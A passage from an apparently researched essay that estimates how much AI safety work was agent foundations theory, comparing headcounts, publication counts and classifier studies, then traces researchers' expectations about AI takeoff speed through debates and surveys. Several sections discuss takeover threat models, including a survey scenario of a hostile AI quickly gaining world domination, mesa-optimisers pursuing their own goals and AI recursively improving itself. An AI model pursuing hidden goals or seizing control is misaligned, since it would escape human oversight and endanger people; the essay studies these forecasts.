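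Even the narrowest definition gives 26 theorists in 2023, compared with 17 at the agent foundations organisations in McAleese's table for 2022. One reason for the difference is that the agenda count includes small projects inside larger institutions. For instance, four to eight people were using causal models to study agents' incentives. Some of them were at DeepMind, which McAleese's table lists entirely under miscellaneous technical research.

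The figures in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* are very rough. Each entry is based on about an hour of work and only public information. Many agendas, including ARC's theoretical work, have only a question mark instead of a figure. The review first listed one to ten people for Altair's theory project, before Altair gave a figure of two.

In the 2025 edition, Arb Research put the number of people tuning models by optimising their output at more than 500 "in some sense". The 2023 figure for much the same work was 1,000. Companies did not halve these teams during a boom in AI, so the gap reflects the difficulty of guessing more than any change in the field. For a smaller agenda, using weak models to supervise stronger ones, the website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 2 to 20 FTEs. If every theoretical agenda had a range that wide, the editions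 could not show whether theory grew or shrank between years.

### Asking researchers directly

Another way to count researchers is to ask them how they divide their time instead of labelling them from outside. Someone at MIRI could then report spending half a year on decision theory and half a year on programming, which a reader couldn't learn from a team page.

A survey to measure this split would need many more responses than surveys of this field have usually received. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people at organisations that work on AI risk, and is mainly about how large they thought the risk was. If a survey of the same size found 10 theorists, or 23%, the margin of sampling error would be about 12 percentage points either way. It could not distinguish a field that was one tenth theory from one that was one third.

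Uneven response rates could distort the results as much. If theorists were twice as likely as other researchers to answer, a field with a true theory share of 13% would also produce a result of 23%. Researchers in the 2022 "other" group would be the hardest to reach, since they have no employer to pass on a questionnaire, and the most important to include. In the survey of 44, MIRI staff gave much higher estimates of the risk than everyone else, so the average estimate also depended on how many of them replied.

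## Counting publications

Budgets and headcounts usually put a whole organisation under one label, but publications can be sorted one at a time, so a CHAI theorem counts as theory and a CHAI experiment as ML safety. Publications are also public, and most have dates. But agent foundations' share ranges from about 1% to 35% across published counts, mainly because the people counting searched in different places.

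### Lists compiled by hand

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released their database, whose inclusion rule Steinhardt disputed. They asked 17 organisations with an interest in the safety of transformative AI for lists of their work, and found more papers in the references of review articles. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formal research by those organisations from 2016 to 2020. This part has about 360 items, including journal articles, conference papers, unreviewed manuscripts and books, but no blog posts. The other 570 or so items are older, less formal or from other organisations, and the database covers such work less completely.

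The labels "technical" and "meta" are too coarse to show what share of the publications was theoretical. "Technical" covers everything from decision theory to robustness, and "meta" covers subjects such as forecasting and governance.

The number of technical papers fell sharply in the database's last year, but the size of the fall depends on what else is included:

| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 |
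|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| The same, plus blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation for the fall. Organisations take time to learn what their own researchers have published, and a review article can't cite papers that came out after it. These delays make the last year of a list like this a poor guide to any trend, but they don't explain why the number of meta papers did not fall too.

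MIRI's own bibliography is easier to sort by subject. It lists 88 items for 2012 to 2021 and none for 2022. In the next table, "borderline" items are mostly conceptual alignment work or formal results about learning systems. The 25 items that are neither borderline nor agent foundations cover forecasting, strategy, ethics and history.

| Year | All items | Agent foundations | Borderline | MIRI's spending ($ million) |
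|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 2013 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2014 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2015 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1.76 |
| 2017 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2.12 |
| 2018 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.66 |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6.05 |
| 2020–21 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 14.53 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.33 |

Counting MIRI's whole 2012 budget as theory would be a mistake, because its publications that year were about predicting AI, the advantages of digital minds and similar subjects. Its work on agent foundations jumped in 2013 and accounted for 33 of its 53 items from 2013 to 2015.

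After 2016, the table mostly reflects MIRI's growing secrecy. MIRI spent about $100,000 per agent foundations item from 2013 to 2015 and about $5 million per item from 2019 to 2021. By the later period, it had stopped disclosing research by default and was spending much of its money on other projects, so the increase does not mean that its researchers became fifty times less productive.

Combining the two lists gives a rough minimum for theory's share of formal papers. MIRI's bibliography has 16 agent foundations items from 2016 to 2020. If Riedel and Deibel's database includes all of them, they make up 4% of its roughly 360 formal papers, technical and meta together. The two from 2019 make up 3% of that year's 73 technical papers. If MIRI had released nine such papers in 2019, as it did in 2016, the share would have been 11%. Including theoretical papers from other organisations would raise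 all these figures.

The lists also follow different dating rules. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper, appears in MIRI's bibliography under 2017, when it first came out. Riedel and Deibel moved it to 2020, when a journal published it. Under their rule, the count for a past year can shrink as manuscripts from that year reach journals.

The count also includes some results more than once. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, accounts for three of MIRI's items: the full paper, an abridged version and a conference paper. Two of the 2014 items, by the same six people, report the same work on cooperation between programs. Merging these versions reduces the 51 agent foundations items to 48. Even then, a brief technical note counts as much as the full paper on logical induction.

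The pseudonymous writer Larks reviewed the field's research every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors compare each organisation's output with its budget. The 2021 review sorts papers by subject using 21 tags, including "AgentFoundations". Larks called the tags unscientific, but tagging individual papers can identify theory that a label for a whole organisation misses. For example, a headcount that files CHAI under ML safety would miss a CHAI paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Larks tagged as agent foundations. In their model, a person cares about several things but gives a robot a goal that leaves some of them out. Because everything draws on the same limited resources, the robot sacrifices whatever the goal omits.

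Counting theory papers would require checking several tags, because no single tag covers them all. For example, Larks tagged an FHI paper on causal diagrams of games as game theory, although it is also formal work on agents.

Larks's coverage also favours small organisations. As Larks pointed out, a group that publishes one report gets complete coverage, while a large academic centre gets only a sample. Suppose a theory group publishes three papers and an ML group publishes 40, and the review discusses all three theory papers but only ten of the ML papers. Theory is 7% of the 43 papers published but 23% of the 13 reviewed. The selection suited Larks's purpose of picking out work that mattered to donors, but it makes tag counts a poor basis for estimating theory's share of publications.

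### Clustering articles by their text

Researchers can avoid choosing categories in advance by letting an algorithm group similar texts. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this in *Researching Alignment Research* with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers, often before peer review. Posts made up three quarters of the material.

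They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. A second program, UMAP, compressed the lists until the team could plot the articles on a map. They then divided the articles into groups with a standard method called k-means. It chooses a centre for each group and assigns every article to the nearest centre, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

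$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of article $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$. Adding groups always allows a smaller sum, so the researchers looked for the point where another group would bring little improvement. That gave them five:

| Cluster | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | 21% |
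| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 19% |
| Agent alignment (mostly reinforcement learning) | 567 | 18% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% |

Foundations make up 35% of technical articles, a category that excludes governance. These figures are approximate because the clusters add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources combined.

The 35% is an imprecise measure of agent foundations. Kirchner and colleagues named the k-means clusters themselves, after skimming the articles and looking at who wrote the most in each. In their supplement they call the largest cluster "agent foundations", but in a shorter account, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, they describe it as work on "formal and robust conceptual foundations". The second description would also cover a good deal of conceptual alignment work, so 35% is better compared with theory shares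 that count conceptual work as theory.

The clusters may also partly reflect writing style. Kirchner and colleagues warned that format differences between forum posts and papers bias the numbers SPECTER produces. Because foundations articles appeared mostly on the forum, an informal post about learned systems could be placed near them partly because of its style.

The number of articles also depends heavily on a few prolific people. Six researchers had each published more than 60 articles, and output was more unequal in foundations than in any other cluster. If one theorist writes 60 posts while 20 experimenters write three papers each, the theorist writes half the articles. Giving each author one label would not work either, because Stuart Armstrong, then at FHI, wrote prolifically in all five clusters.

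From 2012 to 2022, the combined output of forum posts and arXiv papers grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. Forum posts grew quickly, but arXiv papers seemed to decline in the last few years. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a gap in their data, because they had started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added newer papers by hand, very cautiously.

To find the missing papers, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers they cite. They then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and added those that scored above 75%. With these additions, arXiv output also rose rapidly. Many of the added papers fell between the foundations and agent alignment clusters on the map. The five cluster sizes predate this correction, so they probably overstate the share of foundations in recent years.

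Separate shares for posts and papers would be more useful than the combined figure. If nine tenths of the foundations cluster came from the forum, for example, foundations would make up 42% of posts but only 14% of papers. These percentages are based on all 2,845 articles in the two sources, including those on governance.

Counting a post as a fifth of a paper would reduce the combined share from 35% to 24%, and counting it as a tenth would reduce the share to 20%. The nine-tenths figure is an assumption, but Kirchner and colleagues have released their dataset, so someone could replace it with the real proportion and calculate the shares year by year.

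### Classification by a language model

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts. It placed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 subjects. Agent foundations accounted for 27 papers, or 1.2% of the safety papers, compared with 657 for interpretability, which tries to explain the inner workings of AI models.

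The 1.2% describes recent research much better than it describes the years before 2022:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

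About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, and only 114 date from 2019 to 2022. The study gives the number of agent foundations papers only for all eight years together. If their share had been 1.2% throughout, the expected number for 2019 to 2022 would be 1.3, and the chance of finding none would be about one in four. Counts this small therefore cannot show whether theory was rising or falling.

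Small classification errors also matter more in the early years. Between 2019 and 2022 the conferences accepted about 15,900 papers that the model did not classify as safety. If the model wrongly classified one in a thousand ordinary papers as safety, about 16 of the 114 papers it classified as safety would be errors. The model's instructions and its reasoning for each paper are public, so anyone could check all 114 by hand in a few days.

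A paper's connection to safety may also be unclear from its abstract. Larks found an example in FHI's 2021 research, a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues about a program that learns by imitating a teacher. The program keeps several plausible models of the teacher and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model assigns 70% to action A and 30% to action B, and another assigns 40% and 60%, the program chooses A with probability 40% and B with probability 30%, and asks the teacher for help the remaining 30% of the time. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such a program rarely does anything catastrophic that its teacher would not do.

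In a forum post, the researchers said they aimed to guard against learned systems that pursue goals of their own. Such a system is usually called a "mesa-optimiser", but Larks found that "mesa" appeared nowhere in the paper, perhaps because of its reviewers. A language model that read only the title and abstract could easily classify such work as general machine learning.

The conference study also covers a different group of researchers from the other counts. Five of its nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the researchers could retrieve. Most of the growth came from people outside the older safety community, who rarely work on idealised agents. Theory's share of conference papers could therefore fall even if nobody inside that community changed subject.

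### Events and keywords

The 2026 dataset of 79 grants is part of a larger table of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, including papers, grants, and organisations opening or closing. Its author grouped the events by subject, and the share labelled "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This fall is weak evidence of a large move away from theory.

The 2005–2013 period has only nine events, so 67% is six events. Four of those six appear to be the founding of institutes that study broad strategic questions, such as FHI. The category also includes forecasting and research on learning human values. The theory share is 22%, or two events, both in agent foundations. They are the founding of MIRI and its turn to mathematics in 2013. MIRI published 11 agent foundations items in 2013 alone, more than the number of events in the dataset for all nine years.

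The final period has 82 events, excluding grants and other funding. If the 6% is a share of those 82, foundations and strategy still had about five events, almost as many as before. The share fell mainly because the author recorded far more events of other kinds. Some of that increase probably reflects real growth, but the author also searched recent years much more thoroughly, and warns that the event counts measure how much went into the dataset, not how much work the field did.

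An event can also mark a decline. The only agent foundations event after 2021 is MIRI's move away from technical research in 2024, which the event count includes as agent foundations activity. According to MIRI's *AI Alignment*, alignment research is now a fairly small part of its work.

The same author also searched arXiv titles and abstracts for phrases associated with 23 subjects. Agent foundations barely appears before 2024, because people did theoretical work for years without using the name. A search for the phrase could therefore miss much of this work. Of the 51 agent foundations items in MIRI's bibliography, only one has the phrase in its title, and that one originally had a different title.

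Keyword counts lag behind empirical work too. Phrases associated with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the backflipping robot, matched 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, though researchers had been using the technique since at least 2017. Much of the later growth came from companies adopting it as a standard way to train chatbots, and many of those papers may have had little to do with safety. Dividing the agent foundations count by the sum of all the subject counts would therefore understate theory for several reasons. It would also count papers that match several subjects more than once.

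The author's combined search, which counts each paper once, found 351 safety papers on arXiv in 2021 and 427 in 2022. MIRI's two agent foundations papers from 2021 make up 0.6% of that year's total. This is a minimum for theory's share, because theorists elsewhere also posted papers.

### How the choice of venue changes the share

The theory shares from the four methods are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of publication:

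| Count | Total | Theory share |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's items in Riedel and Deibel's database | About 360 formal safety papers, 2016–2020 | 4% or more |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,818 technical articles, mostly forum posts, to 2022 | 35% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 conference papers, 2019–2026 | 1.2% |
| 2026 dataset of events | 9 events, 2005–2013 | 22% |

Agent foundations researchers seldom published at the big machine learning conferences. None of MIRI's 51 agent foundations items appeared in the main programme of ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so the conference study would have missed them all even with a perfect classifier. One was a workshop paper at ICLR in 2019, but the study excludes workshops. Others went to philosophy and logic journals or to smaller conferences on reasoning and general AI. For 24 of the 51, including all 11 from 2013, the bibliography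 lists no outlet except MIRI itself.

The conferences also leave out much empirical research. Riedel and Deibel found 92 formal technical papers from 2019, while the conference study found nine. The two projects defined safety differently, so the nine are not simply a subset of the 92, but definitions alone can't explain such a large gap. According to the conference study, much safety research appears as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and its own results measure how safety fits into mainstream AI research.

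Forum counts have the opposite bias and overstate theory's share. Theorists used the Alignment Forum to publish partial results and discuss each other's ideas, while many academics and company researchers put their effort into papers. Suppose a field has 10 theorists and 40 experimenters. Each theorist writes ten posts a year and one conference paper every five years, while each experimenter writes one post and one conference paper a year. Theorists are 20% of the researchers, but each year they write 100 of the 140 posts (71%) and two of the 42 conference papers (5%).

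Theory can be a tiny share of the results in a very broad search of academic journals and conferences. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, which it puts at 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, nearly a hundred times the 585 that the conference study found for the same years. Even 560 agent foundations papers would be 1% of that total.

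If an estimator knew how much each kind of researcher published in a given venue, the theory share of researchers would be

$$\frac{P_T / r_T}{P_T / r_T + P_E / r_E}$$

Here $P_T$ and $P_E$ are the numbers of theoretical and empirical publications, and $r_T$ and $r_E$ are the numbers that one theorist and one experimenter produce in a year. In the invented field, the conference figures give 2/0.2 = 10 theorists and 40/1 = 40 experimenters, so the estimated share of theorists is 20%, which is correct.

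Publication rates change, which makes it hard to estimate the number of researchers from their publications. In 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and listed nine agent foundations publications, or about 1.3 per fellow. From 2019 to 2021 it had about ten researchers and listed four, or roughly 0.13 per researcher per year. Someone applying the 2016 rate to the later publications would conclude that MIRI had only one theorist left.

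## Measuring what researchers expected about takeoff

Changing views of takeoff might explain the fall in theory's share, but testing this requires a dated record of what researchers expected. Published arguments show what a few prominent people believed. Surveys cover many more people, but most of them did not work on safety.

### Arguments from 2008 to 2021

The record starts in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated takeoff in a long series of blog posts. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually over decades, much as the Industrial Revolution had. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

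Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the case for a fast takeoff without setting a maximum length for one. He treated the return on cognitive investment as the important quantity, meaning how much further improvement a system gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. One of his examples was Moore's law, under which human engineers were then doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months. Minds running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why their next doubling should also take 18 months. He proposed that people on every side write down the returns they assumed as curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

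Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined takeoff by its length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought that a takeoff would probably be explosive, and expressed its speed as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement increases optimisation power. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

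Two pieces published a day apart in February 2018 challenged the case for a sudden jump. The first, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, made a little over five years of progress in a single jump in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five such jumps. It reviewed the arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, but considered the question open.

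This conclusion does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI Impacts pointed out that a feedback loop could finish very quickly without a discontinuity, because each step may be only slightly faster than the last. It doubted such a loop because positive feedback, though common, rarely goes fast enough and far enough to dominate.

In the second piece, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone built AGI, someone would build a slightly worse version that would already transform the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

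The same takeoff can be classified differently under these definitions. If AI took two years to go from human ability to far beyond it, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow. Christiano would call it slow if the economy had already doubled in four years, but fast if output had grown at 3% a year until the takeoff began and then doubled within a year. A record that lists each writer only as "fast" or "slow" will therefore mix differences in definition with differences in what writers expected from AI.

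In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued the point directly in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had written a section-by-section reply to *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky expected no economic boom before AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect, so growth would stay at about 5% a year until then. He rejected the assumption that a system with 95% of the necessary technology would have a comparable share of the impact, since chimpanzees have most of the biology behind human intelligence and have built nothing like a spaceship. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies would try to make AI useful at every stage.

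Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month or an hour, and compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next round, an initial 1,000 dwindle to almost none after 10,000 rounds. If they produce 1,001, the initial 1,000 grow to about 22 million. On this analogy, a tiny change in an AI's design can make an enormous difference to the result.

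Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that AI research has no equivalent of the neutrons lost in a nuclear chain reaction, so any system that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. The post sides mostly with Christiano, because AI tools were already helping programmers a little without causing any sudden change.

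The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky produced few testable predictions because both expected steady growth at first, though Yudkowsky expected sudden disaster to follow. They eventually agreed on one bet, about when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it is only loosely related to takeoff.

Astral Codex Ten also reports two rough measures of how the audience reacted. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before the debate. In a small poll on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Both measures moved towards a fast takeoff, but the participants were self-selected, and many may not have been safety researchers.

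Between 2008 and 2021, the published arguments became more favourable to a slow takeoff, but the main debaters didn't switch sides. Yudkowsky's view stayed much the same. Christiano replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist. His arguments were better suited to machine learning, whereas Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains.

### Surveys of machine learning researchers

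*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earliest survey to cover takeoff, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 experts in four groups. Respondents expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive less than 30 years after human-level AI. This is compatible with anything from a fast takeoff to one lasting decades.

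AI Impacts has asked more precise questions in three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, which contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 and received 352 responses (21%). The second, in 2022, drew on the same two conferences and had roughly 700 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third, which added four publication venues and received 2,778 responses in 2023 (a 15% response rate).

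Each participant answered only some of the questions. One question presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. Participants chose how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

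Two other questions were about the years after "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, and the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically over the same periods. The table shows the median answers and the combined forecast for when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

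| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans after 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans after 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress after 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress after 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| People who answered the question about the argument | 232 | 386 | 299 |
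| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Machine learning researchers' expectations about takeoff speed hardly changed over seven years, even though their expected arrival date moved 14 years earlier. They evidently treated the two as separate questions, so earlier timelines are poor evidence that their views about takeoff changed.

The stability is less exact than it looks. In 2016, 12% of respondents thought the explosion argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The top three answers and the bottom two each drew half the responses, so a handful of different responses could have moved the median from "about even" to "unlikely". With samples of this size, the difference between two surveys also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a shift of five points could easily have gone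 unnoticed.

Respondents could also agree with the argument without expecting a fast takeoff. A tenfold acceleration over four years would fit its wording, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call that slow. Even Christiano expected AI that develops better AI to cause runaway growth, so he could have answered "quite likely". The question about the first two years after human-level AI separates the camps better, but two years is still long enough to include takeoffs many people call slow.

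Comparisons with the survey by Müller and Bostrom are less reliable because their survey used a different starting point. They defined human-level AI as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than beating people at every task. Small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers in such surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a median arrival time of 17 years when they asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and 34 years when they asked for its probability by a given year.

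Few of these people worked on safety, which is a bigger problem for using their answers to explain the balance of safety research. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Grace and colleagues also showed them an argument by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 63% thought that working on the problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it more valuable. People who had chosen careers in AI safety would have been very unlikely to answer this way, so their views on takeoff could have been very different too.

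### Surveys of safety researchers

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran the survey that comes closest to measuring what AI safety and governance researchers expected about takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses it. They invited 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, CHAI and FHI, along with some independent researchers, and 75 (56%) replied.

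Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among the ways it might have happened. In one of the five named scenarios, called "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single AI system with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Opinions varied widely, and the middle half of respondents gave the Superintelligence scenario between 5% and 20%.

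About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field. This is the best available evidence that safety researchers changed their minds, but the change may not have been about takeoff. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett pointed out that respondents may have come to think other disasters were more likely to happen first.

The answer could fall even if a researcher's view of takeoff speed stayed the same. Suppose that in 2015 a researcher gave a 5% chance to a catastrophe of the kind described in Superintelligence and another 5% to all other AI catastrophes. The Superintelligence scenario then accounted for half the risk. If by 2020 the researcher still gave it 5% but had raised the others to 15%, it would account for only a quarter.

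The 69% is also hard to date, because a respondent's first year could have been 2008 or 2018. Respondents may misremember what they used to think. The survey also excludes anyone who had left the field by 2020, which could skew the figure if people who still expected a fast takeoff were more or less likely to leave.

The survey of 44 people about the size of the risk can't supply the missing data on takeoff expectations, and no survey found so far follows the same safety researchers from 2012 to 2022.

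### Changed minds and new members

The average view in a field can change without anyone in it changing their mind, if the people who join hold different views. Suppose a share $F_1$ of researchers expect a fast takeoff at the start and $F_2$ at the end, and that nobody leaves. Then

$$F_2 - F_1 = w(V - F_1) + (1 - w)(N - F_1)$$

Here $w$ is the fraction of researchers in the final field who were there from the start, $V$ is the share of those veterans who now expect a fast takeoff, and $N$ is the share of newcomers who do. The first term is the effect of veterans changing their minds, and the second is the effect of newcomers.

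In a hypothetical field of 20 people, 14 (70%) expect a fast takeoff. Another 180 people join, 45 of whom expect one. If none of the original 20 change their minds, the share expecting a fast takeoff falls to 59 out of 200, or about 30%. If all 14 reverse their view, it falls to about 23%. The newcomers account for most of the fall in either case.

The real field grew by a similar factor, from about 22 technical researchers in 2014 (assuming steady growth) to 197 in 2022. Even if all 22 had stayed, they would have been 11% of the field in 2022, so their changes of mind could have moved the average by at most 11 percentage points. Any shift beyond that must have come from people who joined after 2014.

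Some of those people could have changed their minds after joining. Someone who arrived in 2016 expecting a fast takeoff but no longer expected one by 2020 counts as a newcomer in the formula. Changes of mind of some kind seem to have been common, given the 69% in the 2020 survey. Separating those changes from the views people arrived with would have required surveying each person about takeoff when they joined and again later.

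Newcomers' views probably also differed between organisations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that interviewees at AI companies said "deep believers" often left academia to join the leading laboratories. If people choose employers that share their expectations, a survey that happens to get more replies from one organisation can suggest that the field's views changed when they did not.

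### Expectations in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts made after 2022 often combine a gradual start with a very fast finish. The model in Open Philanthropy's takeoff report gives a median of about three years for going from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess of less than a year for the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, unless people choose to go slower. A researcher who accepted both estimates could truthfully call takeoff "slow" or "fast", depending on which period the question covered.

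By 2025 the idea of an intelligence explosion had become much more prominent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. In August and September of that year, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research, after inviting 182. Twenty of the 25 named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

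In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies, who said that their employers encouraged them to discuss the possibility. The interviews can't be used to measure a change since 2016, because Field and colleagues sought out people who had worked on related subjects. They also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process of AI building better AI, with no time limit.

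*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could soon compress years of its own progress into months or less. Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument depends on a number, $r$, that resembles the returns Yudkowsky wanted people to write down in 2013. It measures whether better AI adds research capacity faster than new discoveries become harder to make. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if $r$ is below 1, continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

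Estimates from historical data put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. That is well under the five years in AI Impacts' survey question, although the question was about technology in general and this estimate is only about AI.

Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that other bottlenecks might prevent an explosion, such as the time needed to train a leading model, which can be three months or more. The evidence is especially mixed on computing power, because researchers may need ever larger experiments to find out what works in the largest models.

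Events so far fit Christiano's expectation that AI would be a mediocre AI researcher before it was a great one. Anthropic estimated that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. That rise took five months, much longer than the hour or month Yudkowsky suggested in 2021, but far less than the four years in which Christiano expected the world economy to double first.

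## Testing whether takeoff expectations moved the balance

Theory lost most of its early share before anyone published the main case for slow takeoff. MIRI kept growing during that decline, and neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy named takeoff speed as a reason for its decisions about theory. Expectations about takeoff could have mattered more after 2018, when other technical work moved much further ahead of theory, but there is little direct evidence that they did.

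### Timing

By Farquhar's figures, theory fell from 100% of technical safety spending in 2014 to 39% in 2016. Its share of researchers fell from about 46% to 28% over the same period. In February 2018, Christiano and AI Impacts published their arguments against a sudden jump. The fall in theory's spending share had probably slowed by then, since the forecast for 2017 was 37%.

A change in takeoff expectations could have affected spending only if it came before the funding decisions. FLI asked for research proposals in the first half of 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and its awards paid for most of the academic work in 2016. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known argument for an explosive takeoff, came out only in 2014. Farquhar dates the field's rapid growth from that book in the article that AI Impacts republished. If views of takeoff had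 determined the split between theory and empirical work, money should have moved towards theory after the book came out.

Private views on takeoff could have shifted before anyone wrote them down. Hanson had argued since 2008 that change would be gradual, and Christiano may have discussed his view with colleagues for years before publishing it. But to affect spending in 2015 and 2016, the shift would have had to reach the people who decided on it, mainly at companies and FLI, and no survey or dated record shows that it did.

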